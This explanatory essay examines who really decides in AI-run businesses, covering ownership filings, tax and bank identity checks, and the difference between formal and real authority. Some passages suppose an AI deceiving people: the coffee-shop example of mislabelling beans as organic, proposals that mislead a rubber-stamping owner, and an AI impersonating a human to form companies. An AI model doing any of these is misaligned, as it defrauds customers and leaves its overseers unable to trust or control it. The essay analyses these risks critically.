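# Human owners of AI-run businesses, and how to tell who decides

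## What the human behind an AI-run business supplies

An AI-run business is a company in which an AI system, rather than a manager or staff, makes the everyday commercial choices, such as what to sell, what to charge and which supplier to use. Founders now often say their companies work this way. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes two entrepreneurs in Helsinki whose AI system co-ordinates a budget of roughly $500,000 to build a laboratory. It also repeats an investor's account of a start-up that has no employees and a drug already in animal testing. But a company without employees still involves people. No AI yet has legal personhood, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, so somebody else has to own the company. Usually, the owner also opened the bank account and can switch the software off.

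In a hypothetical small online coffee shop, an AI sets the prices, orders the beans and answers customers' emails. A woman owns the company behind the shop, passed the bank's identity check and holds the password that stops the software. Most weeks she does nothing else for the shop, which raises the question of whether she or the AI runs it.

*What would have to be true for an AI to run* (2026), an essay on the beveridge-io website, uses the term "human wrapper" for the person or people who supply what an AI-run venture cannot supply itself. It lists five such things: a legal shell to trade through, a relationship with a bank, exposure to regulators and their rules, help with exceptions, and the power to shut the system down.

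### The five things the human keeps

The legal shell is the registered company in whose name the AI trades. A small American venture will often use a limited liability company (LLC), which a founder creates by filing articles of organization under state law. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, an LLC's owners, called members, are generally not personally liable for its debts. Most states allow an LLC to have a single member, and the IRS's *Limited liability company (LLC)* adds that a member may be a corporation, another LLC or a foreign entity. By default, the IRS treats a one-member LLC as part of its owner's income tax return, so the owner reports whatever the AI earns there.

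Owning an LLC and running it are separate roles, and whoever runs it is the manager. Under Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act*, an LLC's members, who own it, also manage it unless their LLC agreement says otherwise. If the coffee-shop owner registered in Delaware and wrote nothing down about management, she is both member and manager, even if she never looks at the orders.

Because one company can own another, the owner named on a register may not be a human. Investigators and banks therefore look for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company. A nominal owner is a person who owns the company on paper but makes few or none of its decisions. Extra layers of ownership make the people behind a company harder to trace, but those people are still there. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) observes that when one entity buys another that has no board,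 the buyer's own human managers still provide an indirect link. Similarly, ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), a column for anti-money-laundering staff, says that when criminals abuse shell companies, some trafficker or corrupt politician is still responsible, although it expects that AI may soon change this.

A bank relationship starts with a check on who the customer is. Meow, which offers business accounts for AI agents to operate, says in *What Compliance Implications Come With Letting an AI Agent Operate* that the business is always the account holder and remains responsible for everything that happens on the account. Under its arrangement, a human has to complete identity verification, however much of the operation the AI later takes over. The AI then acts as a delegate, within spending limits the account holder sets. Because Meow is describing its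 own product, its description is weak evidence of how well the controls work, but fair evidence of what Meow thinks its partner banks require. An opinion piece in American Banker, *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, goes further, suggesting that money-laundering and sanctions rules might oblige banks to tie every AI agent to a verified customer.

Compliance exposure means being the person who answers when the business breaks a rule, such as a sales tax requirement, a marketplace's terms or a promise to a customer. Podcast host Bidemi Ologunde, in *Can an AI Agent Legally Own a Company?*, notes that most entities applying for a US employer tax number must name a "responsible party", who must be a person who owns or controls the entity and manages its money. A company can also be liable for what its AI tells customers. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told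 a bereaved man that he could book at full price and claim a discount later. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recounts how the airline denied liability for the chatbot's statement and lost when the tribunal rejected that defence. If the coffee shop's AI made the same mistake, the LLC would owe the refund and the owner would have to deal with the complaint.

Exception handling covers whatever falls outside the routine, such as a disputed charge, a pallet of the wrong beans or an outage on the day of a sale. Of the five functions, it is the one software can most plausibly take over. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, operates three small digital businesses with a network of AI agents called Steve. During a website update, two of the agents kept handing the same task back to each other, partly because one lacked the access to do it. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001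 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the system eventually changed its own rules, and a co-ordinating agent now settles such disputes. This is only one incident, from a company promoting a launch, and other founders who use AI agents report more work for themselves. Inc. Russia's summary of their experience says they still have to check the work, correct mistakes and keep setting new tasks, and that automation sometimes leaves them with more decisions than before.

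The owner also supplies shutdown authority, which is the right and the practical ability to halt the AI and wind up its business. An owner can halt the AI without winding up the business. The coffee-shop owner can stop the software in a second with a password, but forty customers will have paid for beans that nobody will post, and a supplier's invoice will still be due on Friday.

Some writers want to design businesses around this division of labour. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes two European companies, an operating company in which an advanced AI does the daily work and a holding company controlled by a natural person. The holding company owns the operating company, bears ultimate liability, and holds the veto and the off switch.

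### Two meanings of "agent"

Much of the confusion about these businesses comes from the word "agent". Computer scientists use it for software that takes in information and acts on it to reach a goal. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, under the principal's control, after both have agreed to the arrangement. Desai and Riedl say that a software agent is a tool that augments what its user can do, while a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality.

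Suppose the owner of the coffee shop had hired a human to run it. That manager would owe her a duty of loyalty, and if he exceeded his authority, he could lose his pay or become personally liable for the deal he struck. Knowing this keeps him careful. Software cannot consent to the relationship and has nothing to lose, so Desai and Riedl propose controlling it through technical limits and training instead of penalties. They suggest the owner is better off with software in one respect, because it has far less room to disobey than a human manager and a programmer can require it to report what it does, though she still has to read the reports.

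Neither a human agent nor an AI agent can be given complete instructions. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss tells them to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning and then gets on the phone. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75, and the law will probably treat that as authorised, since a reasonable person could believe the boss wanted it. An instruction like "Keep the shop in stock and profitable" leaves far more unspecified, and whoever works out the rest from day to day is making most of the decisions.

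### What the "human wrapper" essay claims

The beveridge-io essay is one commentator's unsigned opinion, drafted in March 2026, and it reports no original data. It is useful because it sets a checkable standard. It starts by distinguishing a demonstration from a business.

| Layer | What a demonstration can do | What a real business still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Pick a product, write the copy, set a first price | Revise strategy over weeks or months as margins, demand or competition change |
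| Memory | Store notes and recent context | Keep customer records, accounts and policies continuous |
| Execution | Send messages, place orders, change prices | Cope with reversals, disputes, supplier mistakes and outages |
| Economics | Earn or spend money in a narrow sandbox | Track real costs per sale, cash limits, fraud risk and reinvestment |
| Institutional interface | Simulate ownership, or use a human quietly in the background | Work through actual legal, banking, tax and liability structures |

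The commentator keeps returning to the last row because, in the commentator's view, people mistake an institutional problem for one of machine intelligence. The example given of a system that "almost crosses the line" is Project Vend, in which the AI developer Anthropic let its Claude model run a small office shop.

To take a claim of autonomy much more seriously, the commentator would want to see an AI do five things for a sustained period:

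1. choose or adapt a business model, instead of executing a fixed playbook;
2. control a real operating budget with explicit limits;
3. keep its memory and accounts in good enough order to survive long-running work;
4. handle exceptions without freezing or bluffing;
5. work within a governance structure where human oversight is narrow and visible, and does not secretly do everything important.

Where a human still holds all five of the wrapper's functions, the conclusion is that "the agent is not the business. It is an aggressive subsystem." Even an AI that met every condition would fit only a weaker description, "machine-directed business execution inside a human legal shell with unusually thin human intervention". Human intervention is thin in this sense if removing it would change few of the business's important outcomes.

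The essay's verdict is too quick. An absentee landlord can own a pub through an LLC, hold its bank account, answer to the licensing board and have the power to sack the publican at will, yet nobody concludes that he runs the pub. He is in the same position as the coffee-shop owner on four of the five functions, and nobody calls the publican a subsystem. Ownership, banking and regulatory duties also fall to humans by default under present law, so their presence cannot distinguish a business that an AI directs from one where it drafts emails. (A Delaware draft bill would loosen this somewhat, but Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, reports that it would still require a single human.) Businesses do differ in who deals with the exceptions, and in whether anyone uses the right to approve or stop things in a way that changes what happens. The essay's fifth condition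 captures this better than its verdict does.

The comparison with the publican is limited because he can sign a lease, be sued and be struck off, while the AI cannot. This is a good reason to keep asking about the wrapper even when it is idle.

### Three answers to "who is the decision-maker?"

Suppose the coffee shop's usual supplier raises its prices. The AI switches to a cheaper supplier and sells the new beans as organic, though they aren't. A customer complains, and then a regulator writes to the shop.

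Who decided on this purchase depends on whether the question is about formal authority, real authority or responsibility for the result. The owner had formal authority, the recognised right to decide, because she was the LLC's only member and its manager. The AI had real authority because its judgement determined the outcome, and the owner had never heard of the new supplier. The LLC is responsible for the result. It owes the customer a refund, and the regulator's letter is addressed to the company, although the owner is the one who receives it.

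Small changes to the story would change the answers. If the owner had written a standing instruction never to pay more than $9 a kilo, much of the decision would have come from her judgement, even though the AI placed the order while she slept. If she had clicked "approve" on the switch and thirty other items without reading any of them, she would have exercised only formal authority. If her name were on the papers only as a favour to her brother, who set up the business and took the profits, she would be a nominal owner and he would be the beneficial owner.

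People who write about these businesses tend to choose one of the three meanings without saying so. Andrew D'Souza (2026), in *Principals*, chooses answerability: "Agents can take actions, but only principals can take responsibility." He has a stake in the definition, because he runs an AI company and wants AI systems to become principals. JURIST's commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) shows how answerability can fail on a site where AI agents hire people for small tasks. The agent has no legal identity, no single worker knew what the job was for, and the platform may have disclaimed responsibility in its terms, so someone harmed by the job could know exactly which software made the choice and still have nobody to sue.

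### Two opposite errors, and who gains from them

People can overestimate or underestimate how autonomous these businesses are. They overestimate it when they call a business autonomous even though a human quietly does the important work. The beveridge-io commentator thinks this is common, and that talk of AI businesses often understates how much the wrapper does.

People who sell AI autonomy gain when the human's role is understated. Skyfall describes its product as an "autonomous business harness", yet Stanciuc reports that a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. One of the three businesses has more than doubled its monthly revenue and another is about 3% below its level at purchase, but a buyer can't tell from these figures whether the AI or the approving human is responsible. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* presents a smaller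 venture, with $100 to spend and an AI operator named Tally. It sells a $39 guide to running an AI in the same way, so autonomy is more or less the product. To its credit, the site discloses that a human set up the accounts and handed over a prepaid card before stepping back, but this is the project's own anonymous account, and an outsider would most want to check whether the human did step back.

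The opposite error is to call a business human-run because an owner signs for it. Owners gain from this error. While things go well, they look in control to a bank or a regulator and keep the profits. When something goes wrong, they can truthfully say that they decided nothing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how this can leave outsiders with the loss, because the AI cannot be sued and the owner may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw its particular choices. Ologunde calls the extreme version, a risky venture inside an AI-controlled shell with no accountable human, a "perfect liability sink". Making the AI a legal person might not help, since *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that it could let people "hide behind synthetic fronts". The Air Canada ruling suggests that tribunals will not readily let a company blame its software, but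 the defendant there was a large airline with money to pay, and a one-person LLC may have very little.

The same owner can profit from both errors at once by telling investors that the AI does everything and telling the bank that a responsible human is in charge. Anyone judging such a business should therefore ask to see what the owner told the bank and compare it with the advertising.

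## First check: who is named on the company papers and the bank account

Six records tie a human to an AI-run business: the bank's file, the formation filing, the operating agreement, the tax registration, the payment processor's file and the keys to any crypto wallet. In the United States, an outsider can usually read only the formation filing and needs the owner's help or a court order for most of the rest. Together, the records nearly always identify a human, but they are much weaker evidence of who makes the decisions.

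### The formation filing and the operating agreement

Delaware calls its articles of organization a certificate of formation. The certificate must give the company's name and the name and address of a registered agent, the person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company, but little else. It does not have to name a member or a manager. An employee of a formation service can sign it, and the signer affirms under penalty of perjury only that the facts in the filing are true. If the coffee-shop owner used such a service, her name may not appear anywhere on the public record.

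Registers can also be wrong. Pape (2026), in *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings*, reports that eight people pleaded guilty in an $11 million scheme that relied on altered or invented registry records. The ring used those records to open accounts in the payee's name at about 30 institutions. A register extract is good evidence that somebody filed a paper, but only moderate evidence that what the paper says is true.

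The operating agreement is a private contract that sets out who owns what share of the LLC, who manages it and who may sign for it. Banks want it because the public filing leaves these things out. Meow requires customers to upload one, even though some states don't require one for a single-member LLC. *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) explains that the agreement establishes who may open accounts for the company. Chase asks LLCs for additional papers listing their current members or managers.

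The owner of a one-member LLC signs its operating agreement without swearing to it. She is in effect making a contract with herself, which she can rewrite whenever she likes. A formation service often generates the text automatically, so the word "manager" beside her name may be only the template's default. Changes to the template, such as a clause that leaves pricing to the software or a list of decisions that the member keeps for herself, are better evidence. They show what the owner intended, provided she signed the agreement before anyone started asking questions. The absence of changes shows very little, because most people never edit the template.

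### The tax registration

A company needs an employer identification number (EIN), a federal tax number, for banking and payroll. To get one, someone submits Form SS-4 to the IRS. The form has a line for the "responsible party" and another for that person's tax number. The signer declares, under penalties of perjury, that the application is true, correct and complete.

The IRS's older page *Responsible Parties and Nominees* describes the responsible party as whoever "controls, manages, or directs" the applicant and the disposition of its funds and assets. The current instructions for the form require a level of control that, in practice, *enables* a person to do this. The IRS excludes people who can fund an entity, or are entitled to its property, but have no authority to direct it, such as a child who is a beneficiary. An owner who could redirect the company's money tomorrow qualifies even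 if she hasn't looked at the accounts for a year, so the form doesn't show whether she uses her power to decide.

Software cannot be the responsible party, and for most private businesses neither can another company. As Nossaman's *EIN Kleine Komplikation* explains, businesses used to list one legal entity as the responsible party for another, partly to keep an individual's social security number off the form. From May 2019 the IRS required a social security number or an individual taxpayer number, and a legal entity can never have either. The National Law Review notes exceptions for government bodies and for individuals ineligible for both numbers, as well as a limit of one EIN per responsible party per day. The IRS's online system also checks the person's name for a date of death, and according to an IRS staff memorandum it will not assign an EIN if it finds one.

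The IRS also bars nominees. Its *Correcting Business Information Where a Nominee Was Used* defines a nominee as someone with limited authority to act for an entity, usually for a short time while the entity is being set up. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* says a nominee acts "in name only", can never be the responsible party and cannot sign the form.

A nominal owner breaks this rule if another person holds the control she claims on the form, as when a woman lends her name to a business that her brother controls. The coffee-shop owner doesn't break it, because that owner has full authority over the LLC and leaves its decisions to software. Since no other person holds that control, the owner's answer on the form is true no matter how little the owner does.

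An AI can still fill in the form, as a clerk at a filing service might. According to the State of Connecticut's summary, a third party that files online for a company must keep a paper copy of the SS-4 signed by the responsible party, along with a signed authorisation. Since November 2025, the IRS manual has specified that authorising disclosure to a third party requires a handwritten signature. Anyone investigating a company whose AI "did its own tax registration" should ask for the signed SS-4, which would show that a human at least had the form in front of her.

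### The bank's file

American banks identify the people behind a company under the Customer Due Diligence rule, issued by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The rule has two tests. The ownership test covers every individual who directly or indirectly holds 25% or more of the company's equity. The control test requires one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as a chief executive or a managing member, or anyone else who regularly performs similar functions. One person can satisfy both tests.

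The ownership test may identify nobody. Five partners with 20% each all fall below the 25% threshold, whereas in Arvanaghi's example of three founders at 40%, 35% and 25%, the bank has to identify all of them. The control test always produces a name, and it matters most here because it is the only one that concerns who runs the company. Arvanaghi describes the rule as reaching anyone who "owns or controls 25% or more", which merges the two tests and so loses the control test.

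Suppose the coffee shop's AI regularly performs the functions of a chief operating officer. The bank has nowhere to record this, because the rule requires an individual. The owner can truthfully enter her own name as managing member, because she has the responsibility even if she never exercises it.

Vantage Bank's *Who's Behind the Business?* lists what a company supplies: a name, date of birth, address, tax number and photo ID for the control person and for each owner above the threshold. An authorised representative signs to certify that the information is accurate. Vantage lowers the ownership threshold to 10% for foreign entities, as banks may. The federal rule requires a bank to verify these people's identities, but not that they own or control the company. The bank may accept the customer's word on that unless it has reason to doubt it. A selfie that matches a driving licence can therefore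 confirm an owner's identity without showing that she manages the company.

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report to a federal database, run by FinCEN, anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim final rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. The requirement now applies only to foreign companies that register to do business in a state, and even they need not report owners who are US persons. An ordinary American LLC run by an AI therefore files no federal ownership report, and the bank's file becomes the main record of who owns or controls it.

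### The payment processor and the wallet

A business that takes cards usually has to pass a similar check with its payment processor. TicketSpice, which handles ticket sales, tells organisations that federal law requires financial institutions to record who opens an account and "certain individuals" associated with it. PublicSquare asks merchants for their ultimate beneficial owners and a "business representative", who can be anyone affiliated with the business whom the bank can check, so a part-time bookkeeper might qualify. If the representative at the processor and the control person at the bank are different people, it is worth asking both about their day-to-day work.

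A crypto wallet may have no named human attached to it. Anyone who has the private key, a long secret number, can move the money, and in a self-custodial wallet no bank or exchange holds the key for the user. Bank of Bots, a US start-up, advertised what it called the first loan to an AI agent. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* describes how the agent applied, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received the money in a self-custodial wallet. But the agent's human operator had passed an identity check beforehand.

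A signature shows that someone or something with access to the key approved a transaction, but not whether it was a person or a program, or how many copies of the key exist. The wallet in the Bank of Bots loan was a Safe, a type that lets its creator require several keys for each payment. Anyone can look up on the blockchain how many keys a Safe requires, but not who holds them. The investigator has to ask the operator who else has a key, who keeps the recovery phrase and who has the password to the server where the agent runs. A developer with that password can probably take the wallet from the agent at any time.

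Contracts made with a wallet raise a similar difficulty. The law firm Cahill's *A Ghost at the Table* (2026) notes that an identifiable company runs almost every website people use for decentralised finance, and that the site's terms are generally written for a human who clicks "I agree" or connects the wallet. A record of that step may be the closest thing to a signature.

### Meow: a verified owner and an AI operator

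Meow's account-opening process separates the human owner from the AI operator. As Arvanaghi describes it, the AI signs up with a business email address and reads the passcode from the inbox by itself. It then sends the owner a link to Plaid, an identity-checking service, where she enters her social security number, photographs her driving licence and takes a selfie. Arvanaghi says this step requires a human "by design, not by limitation". It takes her about five minutes, and the AI never sees the documents. Once the check clears, Meow gives the AI a key that lets it read the account and request payments.

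Meow's earlier marketing was less precise. Crawford (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, listed "complete KYC" ("know your customer", the identity check itself) among the jobs a customer could hand to an AI. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* went further, suggesting that the old assumption of a person behind every dollar has "quietly eroded". *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, a page from the venture fund Archetype, more accurately says that the agent "isn't the legal account holder".

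In *Form Your LLC in Claude*, Crawford (2026) describes forming a Delaware company through a conversation with Anthropic's model. He answered Claude's questions about the entity type, state, company name and beneficial owner, then passed the Plaid identity check on his phone. Claude filed the formation papers and the SS-4, applied for the bank account and issued a company card with a $5,000 monthly limit. Crawford says the identity check was the only step that needed a human, and that everything after it ran without further prompts from him.

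His own narrative contradicts this. He also answered questions about the source of the company's funds, and when Claude sent the first invoice, he supplied the customer, the amount and the description. The customer was a friend who had agreed to receive a test invoice. So the AI did the paperwork, while Crawford made all the business decisions. This is a small example of the first of the two errors, made by someone who was trying to document the process.

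Meow's permission settings matter more than its identity check. By default, the AI can only prepare a payment, and a human must approve it. An owner who accepts the risk can instead opt into full autonomy, which lets the AI pay without asking. Nothing in Arvanaghi's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026) suggests that this choice changes the company's papers: the same woman is the beneficial owner, control person and account holder in both cases. An investigator who reads only the identity file therefore cannot tell whether the owner approves every wire or none. It makes sense to request the permission settings as well, with the dates of any changes. Arvanaghi says that Meow records every agent action in the same audit log as human actions.

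The names are even less informative when one owner has many companies. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, advises anyone who runs two or more working agents to give each its own LLC, with a parent company that owns them all and a human who owns the parent. His reasons are sensible and include cleaner books and smaller losses if someone hijacks an agent. One of his headings refers to an "agent-owned LLC", though under his plan the parent owns it. Arvanaghi says the bank will trace such a chain up to a natural person, so it will find the human owner. But if she is listed as control person for twenty companies, it is hard to believe she manages each one. The IRS limit means she would have needed at least twenty days to get all the tax numbers, and their dates would show how fast she added companies.

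### Manfred and the "zero-human company"

ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had set up a company of its own. Its developer, Justice Conder, said in an emailed statement that Manfred had "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation", and that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had done so before. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) reproduces the statement on a page dated 12 April, nearly three weeks before the announcement. An X account in Manfred's name added, "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent." Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes these words with some caution.

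| Step | The claim | The human it requires | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Manfred formed an LLC (Conder's statement has "corporation") | Someone with authority to sign the filing | The state register, given the company's name |
| Tax number | Manfred filed Form SS-4 online and got an EIN in seconds | An individual with a personal tax number, as responsible party | Nothing, since tax filings are confidential |
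| Bank account | Manfred opened a federally insured account in the company's name | A control person and any 25% owner, with identification | Nothing, unless the owner or the bank discloses the file |
| Crypto wallet | Manfred can transact in more than 30 cryptocurrencies | None | Balances and transfers, given the wallet's address |

The accounts conflict over what the human did. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells blockchain services, says that no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times (2026) says that the law allows an AI to incorporate a company "provided a human co-signs" the first filing, but a few paragraphs later it says that the LLC belongs to the agent itself. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* (2026) says that Conder signed as "legal guarantor", which is not a role in forming an LLC. It also says that Conder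 filled in a form and that Manfred ran "the full loop by itself". None of the three includes a copy of any document.

The claim about the tax number is the most revealing, and it points towards a human. The online form normally issues an EIN within seconds, whoever fills it in. The system also expects a personal tax number and checks the named individual for a date of death. So if the claim is true, the application almost certainly carried a real person's name and number. BlockEden.xyz points out that either Conder or another human was listed as the responsible party, in which case Manfred was not the controller on record, or the form was inaccurate. The first is much more likely. BlockEden.xyz also quotes ClawBank's own wording, "ownership and tax rules still applying where required", which sounds like a company that has an owner. BlockEden.xyz raises a concern about the Corporate Transparency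 Act too, but since 2025 that has not been a problem for companies formed in the United States.

Manfred's company is hard to look up because none of these accounts gives its registered name or the state where it is registered. An Ohio filing is plausible, since Conder's firm, Fraction Software LLC, is in Kent, Ohio, but Rentier Digital says that ClawBank can form LLCs in any state. Even an Ohio filing might not show who owns the company, because the state requires an LLC to name an agent for legal papers but not its members. It also remains unknown who passed the bank's identity check and who else can use the wallet. Conder could clear up most of this by publishing the registered name, the signed SS-4 with the tax number blacked out, and the operating agreement.

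Manfred may well have filled in every form unaided, and Griffin is right that completing the whole process from company formation to wallet would be new, but that process is only paperwork. At the time of the announcement, Manfred had not begun the crypto trading that ClawBank built it for, so there were no business decisions to attribute to anyone.

### When the nominee's instructions come from software

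The international standard on nominees comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Its Recommendation 24, tightened in 2022, asks countries to stop people from hiding behind nominee shareholders and directors. A country can require nominees to tell the company and the register that they are nominees and to name the "nominator" who instructs them. It can instead license nominees and keep a record of their nominators, or ban the practice.

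This goes further than the IRS rule because FATF wants the nominee relationship itself on record, while the IRS wants only the true responsible party on one tax form and tells nominees not to list themselves. But FATF defines a nominator as an individual or a legal person, and software is neither. If an AI tells a hired owner which contracts to sign, and no human is directing the AI, the owner acts like a nominee but has no nominator to disclose. If a human is directing the AI, that human is the nominator and the standard works as intended.

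### Does AI make beneficial ownership obsolete?

Andres Knobel, who leads research on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, argues in his ACAMS Today column that AI may make the concept increasingly obsolete. He orders business structures by how far removed the human is from the business. The first is an artisan who sells shoes in his own name, followed by one who forms a company and owns it outright. Next, the owner puts a second company between himself and the first, then adds offshore layers and corporate directors, and later uses AI to design the scheme and forge the identities it needs. In the last structure, an AI creates a company with no human behind it.

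Knobel gives an example of how this could happen by accident. Someone asks an AI to design the most appealing shoe, and the AI decides to test its design by selling it. To sell it, the AI impersonates a human online, forms a company or buys one off the shelf, and opens a bank account. The person who made the request doesn't know the company exists. Knobel thinks such companies would be dangerous because no prison sentence can deter an AI and one AI could create hundreds of them, each with limited liability.

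He says that humanless companies may already exist and that nobody would know, since few countries let the public see who owns a business. That could be true, but he offers no example, and Manfred isn't one. The New Jersey fraud supports a narrower part of his case. People with false records got accounts at about 30 institutions, and an AI that could forge documents equally well might do the same. But this is a weakness in identity checks, and better checks would reduce it without changing the idea of a beneficial owner.

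Beneficial-ownership rules exist mainly to find who profits from a company and who can be held responsible for it. An AI operator changes neither if a real human is on the papers, as is the case for every Meow customer who passes the check honestly. The coffee-shop owner, for example, still collects the profits when an AI picks the beans, so "obsolete" is too strong a word for the rules as they apply to these companies.

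The rules do fail in a way that Knobel hardly discusses. Tests of control seem meant to identify who runs the business, but they accept only a human answer. When an AI makes the decisions, the form still lists the nearest human with formal authority, so it looks just like the form of a business that its owner runs full time. A bank clerk or journalist who reads "control person" as "decision-maker" will then conclude from a signature that a human runs the business. An absentee landlord who leaves his pub to a publican can produce the same misleading form, but in that case the bank could have named the publican.

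Knobel's remedy would not close this gap. He wants every company to have at least one human, preferably a local resident, who proves in person that they exist when the company forms and whenever it changes hands. He would suspend remote company formation until officials can tell real video from fake. The rule would stop an AI from forming a company with a forged passport and expose circular structures in which two companies own each other. But an AI, or a person behind one, could pay somebody to appear in person, and Knobel accepts that a hired nominee would count as a human only "nominally". He would also make the named human liable when no other can be found, which might give a hired owner a reason to watch what the software does.

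It would be simpler to add a line to the bank's form asking owners to list any software that sets prices, chooses suppliers or moves money without approval, and to name the person who configured it. Owners could lie, as they can elsewhere on the form, but nobody currently asks them for this information. Delaware may bring about similar disclosure through company law. Its Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), wants to "wrap AI in legal form", and the state's draft bill would create a type of company whose manager is openly an AI.

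## Second check: whether the owner's approvals decide anything

Approval rules like those at Meow and Skyfall formally give a human the final decision, but an owner who approves things she knows nothing about is letting the AI choose. Economists modeled this problem long before there were AIs to supervise.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how someone can have formal authority (the right to decide) without real authority (actual control). They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Those at the top keep the right to decide, but people further down have the knowledge needed to decide well.

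In their model, a boss (here the coffee-shop owner) and a subordinate (the AI) face several projects, such as new bean suppliers, that look identical until someone investigates. At least one is so bad that neither would risk picking at random. With probability *E*, the owner learns what every option is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The AI does the same with probability *e*. The AI then proposes a supplier, and the owner decides.

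If the owner is informed, she picks the supplier she prefers, whatever the AI proposed. If only the AI is informed, she accepts its proposal because she expects it to turn out better than a guess. If neither is informed, the shop keeps its current supplier. The AI therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose the owner only glances at her approvals and understands one choice in twenty, so *E* = 0.05. The AI researches nine choices in ten well enough to know the best option, so *e* = 0.9. The owner then settles 5% of the choices and the AI settles 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. In the remaining 9.5%, neither knows enough, so nothing changes. If the owner understood half the choices, the AI's share would fall to 45%. A better AI would not reduce her 5%, since that depends only on what she knows.

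A better AI would, however, give her less reason to find out. In the model, becoming informed is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to her, where *B* is the profit from her favourite option, *α* is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the AI's favourite, and *e* is the probability that the AI is informed. If *B* is $1,000 and *α* is 0.8, becoming informed is worth $600 when the AI is informed half the time, but only $280 when it is informed 90% of the time. If studying the suppliers would take $400 worth of her time, she should study them in the first case, but in the second it is sensible to approve the AI's choice without studying them.

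Aghion and Tirole also show that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or a decision is urgent. Each extra subordinate makes it harder for the boss to investigate any of them, so there is reason to doubt the approvals of someone who is the control person for twenty companies. When an opportunity will soon expire, the boss investigates less before saying yes.

Rubber-stamping differs from choosing not to interfere. A boss may know she would prefer another supplier and still approve a small order, because she wants to save her interventions for things that matter. Aghion and Tirole treat this as voluntary restraint. Both kinds of approval look the same in the log, but the restrained boss would have stopped a seriously damaging proposal.

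### If the AI's proposals mislead

The model assumes that the two parties' interests partly overlap, so the subordinate's favourite option is still worth something to the boss. It also assumes limited honesty, in that a subordinate who has learned nothing says so and proposes nothing.

An AI might guess instead. If the owner can't tell a guess from research, she approves both, and the AI now settles 95% of the choices, one in ten of them by guessing.

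Misleading proposals do more damage. If the coffee-shop owner had known that the AI might sell ordinary beans as organic, she would have refused anything she hadn't checked. Because she doesn't know, she keeps approving, and the AI keeps its 85.5% while the results get worse for her. She might even spend an hour reading the AI's supplier report and feel informed, though she has learned only what the AI wrote. *E* should therefore count only the choices on which she had information the AI could not have shaped, such as a certificate number she looked up with the certifier.

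An owner with little time can still protect herself. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that an uninformed boss can withhold approval until she has proof that a proposal isn't harmful, provided the subordinate's information is verifiable. For example, an owner could refuse to approve any new supplier without a certificate she can check. This rule gives her some real authority over purchasing even if she never compares two suppliers.

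The paper's central trade-off probably matters less when the subordinate is an AI. Human subordinates put less effort into finding good projects when they expect the boss to overrule them, so bosses have a reason to interfere less. An AI will presumably research suppliers just as thoroughly after fifty refusals, so its owner loses less by checking its proposals.

### The legal test of meaningful human involvement

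Data-protection law draws a similar line for decisions about people. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as it stood in 2023, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Under European guidelines from 2018, a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee sign off whatever the software produces. The guidelines require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a post from Spain's data protection authority, quotes the main passage.

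The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA said that it only sent information and that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring and the lender generally couldn't.

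In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the banks had formal authority while the score had real authority. The evidence was that refusals closely followed low scores, but a loan officer who studied every file and agreed with the score would produce the same pattern. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to whether the human was paying attention, though it is a good guide to how far a decision depends on software.

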